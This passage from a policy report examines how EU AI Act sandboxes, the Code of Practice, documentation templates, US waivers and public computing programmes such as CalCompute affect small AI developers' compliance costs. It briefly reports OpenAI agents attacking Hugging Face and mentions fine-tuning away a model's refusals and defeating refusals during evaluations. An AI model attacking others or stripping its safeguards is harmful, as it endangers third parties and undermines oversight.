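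Marcelin also warns that developers might seek out the least strict authority. The Act strengthens this incentive by requiring every country to recognise participation in any other country's sandbox, with the same legal effects. Common templates for applications and reports should narrow the differences between sandboxes, but they can't make an understaffed authority examine firms closely. A firm could therefore leave a lenient sandbox with an exit report that has the same legal value as one from a demanding sandbox.

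### Can a sandbox handle the Article 55 duties?

The 2026 amendment allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. Most of these are built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or another company in its group. The rest belong to very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep supervision of AI systems in several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts.

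A small company that trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations has a model with systemic risk. The company could apply to a sandbox if it sells a chat assistant based on the model, because the assistant is an AI system under the AI Office's supervision. If it sells only access to the model, it has no system to bring. It could easily get around this by adding components such as a user interface, because the Act's preamble then treats the model as part of a system.

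Even then, it is unclear whether the sandbox plan could include the duties in Article 55. Article 57 requires authorities to give guidance on the "requirements and obligations" in the Act, and Article 55 is in the Act. But the sandbox exists for the "development, training, testing and validation of innovative AI systems", and the Commission's power over models comes from a separate article that the sandbox rules don't mention. The most natural reading is that the company could discuss its model with the AI Office in a sandbox but would get few of the sandbox's legal benefits for that model.

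The exit report's main legal effect is on notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, and neither decides whether a model provider has met Article 55. The report can help with Article 55 only indirectly, if the developer agrees to let the Commission read it. The Commission must then take it into account, as appropriate, in its work under the Act, which includes supervising models. A report that described the model's safety tests could influence that supervision, though the Act doesn't specify how much.

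The protection from fines matters more but is harder to interpret. Article 57 of the AI Act rules out fines for infringements "of this Regulation", without excluding the model rules. In an EU-level sandbox, the AI Office replaces the national authority. The Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, which fines model providers. A developer could therefore argue that good-faith participation also protects it from fines for breaching Article 55.

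The Commission could reply that the plan concerns the assistant and that the protection extends only as far as the plan. The developer would have a financial reason to contest this, because with €20 million in sales it could be fined up to €15 million under the model rules, compared with up to €600,000 for most breaches of the product rules. If the developer won, the sandbox would remove the penalty for neglecting a catastrophic-risk duty while the model was already dangerous. The AI Office could prevent this by stating in the terms of participation that the protection covers only the system, or that it covers the model only if the developer has carried out specific Article 55 tests included in the plan.

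Real-world testing is one of the sandbox's main attractions, but it is a poor way to find catastrophic risks. Suppose each user has a small probability p of using the assistant to prepare a mass attack. The chance that none of n users does so is (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/n. A trial with 10,000 users and no incident is therefore compatible with a p of 0.03%. If 10 million people later used the assistant, that rate would mean 3,000 would-be attackers, and one successful attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The true rate is surely far lower, but a trial of this size can't show that.

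Testers have to try to elicit a model's dangerous abilities in a closed setting, with specialists in biology or computer intrusion. The AI Office could arrange such tests in a sandbox, because Article 57 allows real-world tests but doesn't require them. Its staff could also tell a newcomer which evaluations they regard as state of the art, which a twelve-person company would struggle to work out alone. Participation is free, but the company would still have to pay its own testers, whose salaries make up The Future Society's whole cost estimate for internal testing. The sandbox rules also don't provide for help with securing the model against theft.

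The AI Office might gain more from a sandbox than the developer would. Uuk reports that in November 2026, The Future Society and other organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what model providers declare, including their computing use and evaluation results. A developer in a sandbox would show the AI Office this kind of information before release. But participation is voluntary, so a company with poor test results could stay away. The AI Office would also have to find staff for the sandbox. The Commission is already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk, and that work probably needs the same few specialists.

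### Sandboxes that waive rules

"Sandbox" can also mean a place where some rules don't apply. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, and the Council noted that these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) calls the Commission's September proposal for the text a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The text is a recommendation, so it doesn't bind member states or change the AI Act, whose own sandboxes leave the product duties in place.

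Texas went further in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A state department can admit a company of any size for up to 36 months and waive state laws or licensing rules that would block its test. During that time, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a waived rule. The company must describe the risks and its plan for reducing them when it applies, and then report every quarter. Some rules can't be waived, including the act's bans on AI designed to incite self-harm or crime.

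Utah negotiates terms with each company. Under a 2024 law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a 12-month "regulatory mitigation" agreement and extend it once for another 12 months. The agreement can lower fines, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, and specify when it must compensate users. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI worked alone. In supervising the company this closely, Utah's scheme resembles the EU's more than Texas's does.

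The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal agency's rule for two years, with renewals up to a total of ten. A ten-year waiver is hard to call a test, since it could outlast several generations of the product. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

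| Check | EU AI Act sandbox | Texas | Utah | SANDBOX Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the duties change? | No, apart from some reuse of personal data | Yes, for waived laws | Depends on the agreement | Yes, for waived or modified federal rules |
| Who checks the work? | The authority, during development and testing | A state department, largely from the firm's quarterly reports | The state office, under the agreement | The White House office and the agency concerned |
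| When does the safety work happen? | Before the product goes on sale | Possibly after up to 36 months of use | Possibly after up to 24 months of use | Possibly after up to ten years of use |
| What happens to penalties? | No fines for good-faith participants | None for breaking waived laws | Lower or later fines are possible | None for breaking waived rules |

The EU sandbox passes the first three checks with small reservations. It partly fails the fourth, because a firm can break the AI Act during a test without being fined. That seems a fair exchange for letting the regulator watch, since the firm loses the protection as soon as it ignores the plan, and injured people keep their right to compensation. A risk remains under the second check, because officials who advised a firm for a year and wrote its exit report may find it awkward to judge the result harshly afterwards.

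A waiver can also be sensible. If a state licensing rule assumes that only a human doctor can renew a prescription, guidance can't help an AI company comply, and a supervised exception is the only way to find out whether the rule is out of date. This reasoning doesn't apply to catastrophic-risk duties. Letting a company skip a biological weapons evaluation for three years would teach a legislature little about whether the evaluation was necessary, because in most years no catastrophe would occur with or without it.

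For now, the American waivers do not affect these duties. Texas and Utah have no frontier AI law like California's to waive, and the SANDBOX Act covers federal agency rules, so it would not apply to SB 53 or the laws of New York and Illinois. That could change if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one and had it enforced by an agency whose rules the White House could waive. An EU-style sandbox would also add little in California. Small frontier developers there already face no civil penalty under SB 53, so a promise not to fine them would have no effect, and the sandbox could offer them only advice.

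## Do templates and official guidance make the duties cheaper, or thinner?

Any developer in Europe can download a template, whereas a sandbox helps perhaps a dozen firms at a time. The EU's existing templates make it cheaper to document ordinary facts about a model, such as its size, its licence and the sources of its training data. They help much less with the catastrophic-risk duties in Article 55, for which small firms get a detailed list of what to report and permission to report it more briefly. Small firms must still run every required test, but the shorter reports could leave the AI Office unable to tell whether a firm tested its model well.

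### The Code of Practice

Most of the help for model developers comes through the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the Article 53 duties of all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

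The Code is probably worth more to a small company than to a large one. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and without the Code a twelve-person company would have to pay a lawyer and a safety specialist to work out what that means. The legal protection is limited, though, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, from Google and OpenAI to start-ups such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight of those, mostly little-known firms, are no longer listed, and one new name has been added. The Commission gives no reason, and some of the eight may never have made a general-purpose model, so the drop is only weak evidence that small developers dislike the Code.

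### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a Model Documentation Form for the information Article 53 requires about a model. The developer ticks boxes for the types of input and output and the sources of training data, enters the release date, licence and energy used in training, and writes short passages about the model. The suggested lengths for the passages on design, use and training add up to about 1,500 words, which an engineer who worked on the model could probably draft in a few days.

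Different readers get different fields:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Size range, such as 50 to 100 billion parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
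| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Firms that build on the model should get the fields meant for them without having to ask. They can also request further information, which the developer should normally provide within 14 days. Authorities see the fields meant for them only if the AI Office requests them, states its legal basis and purpose, and limits the request to what is strictly necessary. The public sees the form only if the developer chooses to publish it.

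The documentation duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model needs to document only its own changes.

Like California's seven-item report, the form has no field for dangerous capabilities. It therefore reduces the cost of complying with Article 53 but not Article 55. A developer of a model with systemic risk has to comply with both.

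### The training-data summary

The AI Office published a six-page template for the public summary of training data on 24 July 2025. Developers have to use this template, whereas they can meet the documentation duty without the Code's form. The template has sections on the developer and the model, where the data came from, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and graded what they found on 242 points. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from smaller or open developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. These four scored between 82% and 93% for transparency. A similar document from Microsoft,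 which the company had not labelled as the legal summary, scored 33%.

Small developers can evidently fill in an official template well, and sooner than large developers do. Cost can't be the main reason the large developers had published nothing. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. Open projects also have less to hide, and Bria had little to disclose because it trains only on licensed data. One assessor graded each summary and another checked the grades, but both worked from the published documents, so a clear but false summary could have scored well.

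### Who counts as a provider

Official guidance can save a firm far more work than a template if it establishes that the firm has no duty at all. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Commission published guidelines on the Act's key terms on 18 July 2025. Under their indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a start-up can use up to 10^25 more before it takes on the duties of a model provider, and very few start-ups use close to that much.

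The rule is easy to apply before training starts, but it measures the wrong thing for some dangers. A company can use a tiny fraction of the original computing to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the result could be riskier than a much larger modification that improves the model's Italian. The Code addresses this by committing the original developer to safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. The small firm saves the whole compliance cost, and the protection depends on the original developer's work.

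The Commission also runs an AI Act Service Desk, which takes written questions from firms. The desk can tell a start-up whether a rule applies to it, but it can't run the start-up's evaluations.

### Concessions in the safety chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories do to meet Article 55. A developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk, tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model. The chapter lists the report's contents but has no fillable form like the one for Article 53, so each developer decides how to organise them.

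The drafters wrote that "simplified ways of compliance for SMEs and SMCs, including startups, should be possible", and gave exemption from some reporting commitments as an example. Under the commitments, a small signatory may reduce the detail in its Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". It may also ask the AI Office for help with monitoring the model after release, including giving outside evaluators free access to it. The AI Office "may provide support or resources", so the firm has no right to any, and the offer does not cover tests before release.

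The chapter also simplifies internal oversight. A large signatory normally assigns it to a committee of its supervisory board, while a small one can assign it mainly to a single board member. In a large company, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A small company still needs an executive who monitors risk, but that executive may hold those other roles too. The person who trained the model can therefore also assess it, which may be unavoidable in a company with three executives.

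A reduction based on size conflicts with another principle in the same chapter, that the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk, when a twelve-person company has a dangerous model. The drafters also wrote that signatories should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which gives the AI Office a reason to insist on full detail from such a company. It would help both the AI Office and small firms if the Office said in advance which details those firms may never omit.

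Other reliefs in the chapter depend on the model's abilities and apply to companies of any size. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Reporting and outside access requirements are also lighter for a model that is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. These reliefs suit catastrophic risk better than size classes do, and they help most small developers, since most are behind the frontier. They end when a small developer catches up, which is when the AI Office most needs the information.

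### What a form can do for one duty

A form would help developers describe their risk evaluations. Suppose a twelve-person developer has tested whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Under the Code, it must report all the relevant results, how it ran and scored the tests, and how it brought out the model's full abilities. The chapter doesn't include an official form for these items, but the AI Office could design one.

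| Item in the report | What a form could standardise | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and tasks | Name, subject and number of tasks | Finding or writing tasks that resemble the steps of a real attack |
| Scoring | The grading rule and its margin of error | Having biologists check the grades |
| Bringing out the model's abilities | Tools available, attempts per task, whether the model could refuse | Getting the best performance out of the model |
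| Comparison with people | Number of participants, their training, their scores | Recruiting people and having them do the same tasks |
| Sample answers | At least five random samples per evaluation | Reading them and explaining the odd ones |

The middle column takes little effort to fill in and is still valuable. A developer might report that its model solved only 12% of the tasks. If the model refused most of them, that score is weak evidence of what a user could get from it after defeating the refusals. A box for stating whether the model could refuse would make the problem immediately obvious. A small firm that is allowed to cut detail might leave that information out, perhaps without realising that it matters.

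The rule on samples also shows that the numbers in a form matter a great deal. Suppose the developer's automatic grader misjudges one answer in ten. Five random samples would then contain no misjudged answer 59% of the time (0.9^5), and the AI Office would see nothing wrong. It would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples afterwards, but supplying 29 at the outset would take the developer almost no extra work because it already has the answers on file.

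None of this makes the right-hand column cheaper. If forms cut a third of the €360,000 that The Future Society allowed for documents and quality management, which is a generous assumption, the developer would save €120,000. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is 12% of the compliance cost but less than 1% of the cost of building it.

### Simplified paperwork for high-risk products

Makers of high-risk products get more concessions than model developers, and the European Union's 2026 amendment changed several articles in their favour. But most of the documents these makers need have no publication date.

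Article 11 lets SMEs and SMCs provide their technical documentation in a simplified form. The Commission must design the form, and notified bodies must accept it, so an assessor can't demand the long version instead. But firms that want to simplify must use the Commission's form, so they can't do so until the Commission publishes it. In 2024, the original Act required the Commission to create the form for SMEs. The amendment extended this to SMCs and set no deadline.

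Article 17 requires a quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, and it now names SMCs as well as SMEs. A thirty-person company can have one quality manager where a large one has a department. Every provider must still keep the rigour and level of protection needed for its product to comply, so a small firm may simplify its organisation but may not skip a risk check.

Article 63 goes further by letting SMEs, including start-ups, meet certain parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked enterprises. It does not cover SMCs, although some law-firm summaries include them. A list of planned Commission guidelines, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also mentions SMCs, which may be the source of the confusion.

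The condition on partner and linked enterprises excludes more start-ups than it might seem to. A partner enterprise is, roughly, a company that owns at least 25% of the firm or is at least 25% owned by it. A linked enterprise controls the firm or is controlled by it. Venture capital stakes usually don't exclude a start-up, but a 30% stake held by a car manufacturer does, and so does a sales subsidiary that the start-up set up itself. Only the general principle in Article 17 would then reduce the firm's cost of setting up a quality system.

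| Tool | Who can use it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Providers of general-purpose models | Published in July 2025 |
| Training-data summary template | Providers of general-purpose models | Published in July 2025, compulsory |
| Guidelines on who counts as a model provider | Any firm | Published in July 2025 |
| Simplified documentation form (Article 11) | SMEs and SMCs with high-risk products | Promised, no deadline in the law |
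| Guidelines on simpler quality management (Article 63) | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | Promised, no deadline in the law |
| Guidelines on overlaps with other product laws | Makers of regulated products | Due by 1 August 2027 |
| Template for monitoring products after sale | Makers of high-risk products | Due by 2 September 2027 |

If the Commission delivers the monitoring template on the last permitted day, a start-up that sells hiring software will have three months to use it before the product rules apply. By the time the template arrives, any firm that plans ahead will have paid a consultant to write one.

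### Box-ticking

A company filling in a form can learn to write acceptable answers instead of thinking about its risks. Once a few firms' answers have been accepted, others can copy the wording, and small firms with no safety staff are the most tempted to do so. The app developers' association ACT (2024) still asked, in its reply to a consultation on the Code, for ready-made templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The EU has since supplied templates for documentation and transparency, but the Code contains none for risk assessment, where copied answers would do the most harm.

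The Microsoft document gives an empty answer to the template's question about whether public data went into the training: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues could spot this at once because the question called for a yes or no, and four other developers had given one. They had more trouble with the template's free-text fields, which developers filled in so differently that comparing them was laborious, and they would have liked more structure. Uniform questions don't stop a company from giving empty answers, but they make those answers much easier for a regulator with few staff to find.

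Developers without a template haven't done well either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider", so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. This vagueness also weakens California's law, which lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, because a vague framework is hard to break.

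The criteria come from a risk-management model that one of the researchers helped develop, and a company could reasonably object that nobody yet knows how to run an AI laboratory like a nuclear plant. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That looks like a strong case for a template, since a newcomer could start from the best existing text.

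The results by topic weaken the case for templates on the parts that matter most. On governance, such as who can stop a release, the best practices combined score 75% and the median company 20%. On risk analysis, which includes setting the level of danger at which a company would act, the best practices combined score only 39%, against a median of 17%. A template can spread a good rule about who reports to the board, but not a good method of risk analysis that no company has written down. Because Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, a start-up could also reach 54% by copying, without changing anything it does.

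Signing the Code has not visibly improved public documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories' documentation scored only slightly higher than that of other developers. Signatories did better on information for users, such as intended uses and licences, but had little advantage on training data, bias or energy. This may be partly because the Model Documentation Form is confidential, so the authorities can see the energy figures but the public can't. Developers have to summarise their training data publicly, however, so the form's confidentiality doesn't excuse thin information there.

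### Applying the four checks

The model forms and the training-data template don't change what a developer must do. The permission to shorten the Model Report does change it, at least on paper, because reporting is one of the commitments. For products, the consumer organisation BEUC objected in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Commission's proposal had moved from simplification towards deregulation without clear evidence or an impact assessment. The adopted text of Articles 17 and 63 requires the same level of protection as before. Whether small firms provide that protection depends on guidelines the Commission must write, so BEUC's concern is still fair for Article 63.

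The most serious doubt about the Code concerns who examines a developer's work. A small signatory can have the same executive build the model and monitor its risks, and it can send the AI Office a shorter report. Each concession is defensible alone, but together they remove the internal check and give the AI Office less to review. Outside evaluators could make up for this, but only if a small developer can find and afford them.

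Under the Code, a signatory of any size may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes that it is acting in good faith. It must still finish its risk assessment before release, and it must send an interim report at once that explains why it considers the risk acceptable.

The lower penalty caps for small firms do not apply to model duties. The 2026 amendment extended Article 99's lower cap on SMEs' product fines to SMCs, except for prohibited practices. An SMC with sales of €140 million now risks at most €4.2 million for most breaches of the product rules, down from €15 million. Fines on model providers come under Article 101, which has no lower cap for small firms. The amendment did not change that article, and the Commission has drafted separate procedural rules for it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft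 AI Act procedure rules*. The same SMC could still be fined the full €15 million for neglecting its Article 55 duties.

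## What would CalCompute and other public computing programmes give small developers?

Public computing programmes can give a small developer enough computing to test a model, adapt somebody else's or train a modest one of its own. They rarely give enough to train a model covered by catastrophic-risk rules. A start-up that received 50,000 hours on a modern AI chip, a good grant by current standards, would have less than 1% of the computing needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. CalCompute, California's planned public cluster, offers nothing yet because the state has not funded it.

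Free computing time for training reduces K, a small developer's cost of building a model, and free time for safety tests reduces C, its cost of compliance. The same machine could do both, but training needs hundreds of times more computing than testing.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to regulate models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. An early draft would have required California's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the computing cluster, mainly for research into the safe deployment of large models. The final bill instead called for a consortium to report on a plan for the cluster by January 2026, and only if the state funded the work.

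Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His objection, that the bill applied strict standards to large models without considering how people used them, was unrelated to public computing. Wiener put CalCompute into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto.

The provision, now section 11546.8 of the Government Code, calls for a framework for a public computing cluster that supports research for the public's benefit and widens access to computing. The state must own and host the platform and provide staff to run it and help its users. The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it.

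The ownership rule appears to exclude vouchers for commercial cloud services, which would be the fastest kind of help. A start-up could spend a voucher within days, while a new cluster takes a year or more to build. But a state that owns the cluster can see how people use it and set its own terms.

The consortium has 14 unpaid members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. No seat is reserved for a start-up, although a technical expert could come from one.

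The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must cover seven subjects:

- the cloud computing that public bodies, companies and non-profits in California already have
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- its governance and operation
- the rules for using it, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce
- any proposed contracts or partnerships with outside organisations
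- how the cluster could give priority to existing public employees

The law doesn't name any group of users, so whether a start-up could use CalCompute depends on the fourth item. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the cluster's purpose as supporting AI research and safety testing.

### A consortium without a budget

None of this takes effect until the state appropriates money for it. According to the California Legislature's fiscal analysis, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million but could not break down the figure. The analysis also includes an unknown and possibly significant cost to the University of California if it had to run the cluster.

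StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in a May 2026 review. An independent group already working with the agency then organised a consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, said the agency gave the group its "blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to finish its report by the statutory deadline.

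That report will not be the one the statute requires. The official consortium cannot exist until the legislature appropriates money, and the agency's approval cannot replace that vote or the six appointments reserved for legislative leaders. The agency therefore does not have to submit the group's report, and legislators do not have to consider it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, the advocacy group whose website the unofficial consortium now uses, acknowledged in spring 2026 that nobody could form the official body without funding. On a crowdfunding page, the non-profit CalCompute describes itself as "not a government agency" but also claims to have "the mandate" for the work, though it has the agency's goodwill rather than a mandate.

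The lack of legal status is a fairly small disadvantage, because the official consortium could only have made recommendations. It would have dissolved as soon as it submitted its report, and the legislature would still have had to vote for the money to build anything. A careful cost estimate is just as useful to legislators if an unofficial group writes it.

The group's resources are a bigger concern. Its crowdfunding page asks for $13,700, with $3,700 for language models and $10,000 for rented computing. That is about half a percent of what the agency expected to spend on the same report, though unpaid researchers can make up part of the difference. The group planned to finish its cost analysis in September and its governance proposals in October, but the full report had not appeared by 1 December. In August, the state's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no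 filed report.

The group's accounts of who would use the cluster also differ. The crowdfunding page includes "startup builders", while the UC CalCompute Coalition advertises a platform for public agencies, universities and institutions. Romo spoke to StateScoop about universities, non-profits and community organisations that can't afford commercial AI. Startup founders therefore can't count on access to CalCompute.

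KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the state's community colleges also want $21 million next year for an independent AI network, and that the University of California is considering something similar. These networks would mainly give colleges an alternative to products such as ChatGPT. If the state pays for them first, it may have less money for CalCompute, and universities may have less reason to lobby for it.

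### Programmes that already exist

Other governments have already spent large sums on public compute. The scale figures below come from a spring 2026 comparison by the UC CalCompute Coalition. The coalition wants California to build its own cluster, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortcomings of the federal programme, which it calls too small for national needs.

| Programme | Scale | Main users |
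|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | €7 billion for EU supercomputing, 2021–2027; 15 sites by 2026 | Start-ups, smaller firms and researchers |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Researchers, and small firms with a federal grant |
| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million | UK-based researchers |
| Empire AI, New York | $400 million | Researchers at member universities |

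The European programme is the most open to new companies. In 2024 the EU changed the rules of EuroHPC, the body that runs its shared supercomputers, to let AI start-ups use the machines. In 2025 EuroHPC offered firms up to 5,000 hours of chip time for trials, up to 50,000 hours through a "fast lane", and more for large projects after a fuller review. Smaller firms pay nothing for innovation projects.

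The NAIRR pilot is also free, but a start-up needs a federal grant to qualify, so one that relies only on venture capital can't apply. Britain's programme includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol that opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. New York built Empire AI for its universities. A researcher there who leaves to start a company would presumably lose access when computing becomes the company's largest expense.

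These differences partly match differences in the law. Europe puts the full Article 55 duties on small developers and also lets them use its supercomputers. In the United States, where state laws require little of small developers, public computing mostly serves academics.

### What a grant of computing time can train

The value of these grants depends on how many training operations a chip performs in an hour. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. One chip-hour, meaning one hour on one chip, then yields

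10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations

A model therefore needs about 6.9 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 operations and 69 million to reach 10^26. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, these runs would cost about $14 million and $139 million. The usual estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations implies $1.44 per chip-hour, which is plausible for a company that rents thousands of chips on a long contract. A small firm would probably pay more. These estimates exclude experiments and failed runs, which can use more computing than the final run.

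| Allocation | Chip-hours | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One California professor, 2025 | 13,000 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| EU fast lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 0.72% | 0.07% |
| EU competition, each of four winners, 2024 | 2 million | 2.9 × 10^24 | 29% | 2.9% |
| The whole NAIRR pilot for a year | 43.8 million | 6.3 × 10^25 | 630% | 63% |

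The first row comes from Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*. Xiyi Hang, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, used a computing service shared by California campuses to train models that remove noise from images, and never needed more than five chips at once. The third row covers the Large AI Grand Challenge, in which the European Commission gave four start-ups eight million hours of computing time to share. The table treats all chips as H100s, but the start-ups used older ones, so each winner probably got closer to 10^24 operations.

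Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic might produce five times as many operations per hour, but the maximum fast-lane grant would still provide only 3.6% of 10^25 operations.

A start-up that spent a whole fast-lane grant on training one new model would not reach 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose. If it spent the grant on adapting a large existing model instead, it would stay far below the one-third limit at which it would become the modified model's provider. Grants of this size therefore help firms that have no catastrophic-risk duties.

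The machines are large enough for much more. The whole NAIRR pilot could perform 10^25 operations in 58 days. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, could do it in 12 days and reach 10^26 in four months. This capacity matters more given Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If an efficient newcomer needed 3 × 10^25 operations for a competitive model, it would need all of JUPITER for 36 days, or about $42 million to rent the same amount of computing.

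A government could therefore put one small developer near the frontier, but only by giving it the computing for more than 400 fast-lane grants. Officials would be betting on a single company, which would also have to match the training methods of firms such as Anthropic and rent chips to serve paying customers once the grant ended. Even if the company succeeded, one more frontier developer might not make the public safer.

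Larger machines would shorten the time that one developer needs to occupy them. In 2025 the Commission announced plans for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of those could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in nine days at H100 speeds. If start-ups could get a week on such a machine at a low price, public compute could help them compete at the frontier, and those firms would have the Article 55 duties from their first model.

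### Computing for safety tests

Testing a model takes far less computing than training it. Suppose a twelve-person developer wants to know whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It runs 1,000 tasks 100 times each, and each attempt produces 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), for a total of 5 billion. If a server with eight chips produces 1,000 tokens per second, the test takes about 11,000 chip-hours, less than the professor used in a year.

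At $2 per chip-hour, those tests cost about $22,000. That is 3–6% of The Future Society's estimate for internal testers' salaries, so free computing would save a small developer little money.

Testing AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, can take much more computing. The Next Web (2026) reports that the investigation into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used roughly $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. Investigators had a model read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At $2 per chip-hour, $400,000 would rent 200,000 chip-hours.

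OpenAI provided those credits free. Outside evaluators can't expect every company to pay for an investigation that may embarrass it, and a public cluster would make evaluators less dependent on donated credits. But a cluster can run only the models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are on it, so evaluators would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model. They could use the cluster to test openly released models or models that developers had uploaded, or to go through the records of an incident with an open model.

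California wants independent researchers to test advanced AI systems on CalCompute. In a November 2026 report, the Government Operations Agency recommended a publicly owned cluster for this purpose, according to StateScoop. In *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Johnson (2026) describes the agency's recommendations, including this one, as a blueprint for legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

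The testing proposals in the same package would affect small developers more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If legislators applied this to every frontier developer, a company with little revenue would go from a seven-item report to a full programme of outside tests. Subsidised testing would then help small firms meet an expensive duty. But StateScoop describes access for independent researchers, so a small developer would save money only if its evaluator could use the cluster and charged less as a result.

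### Paying for it with a surcharge

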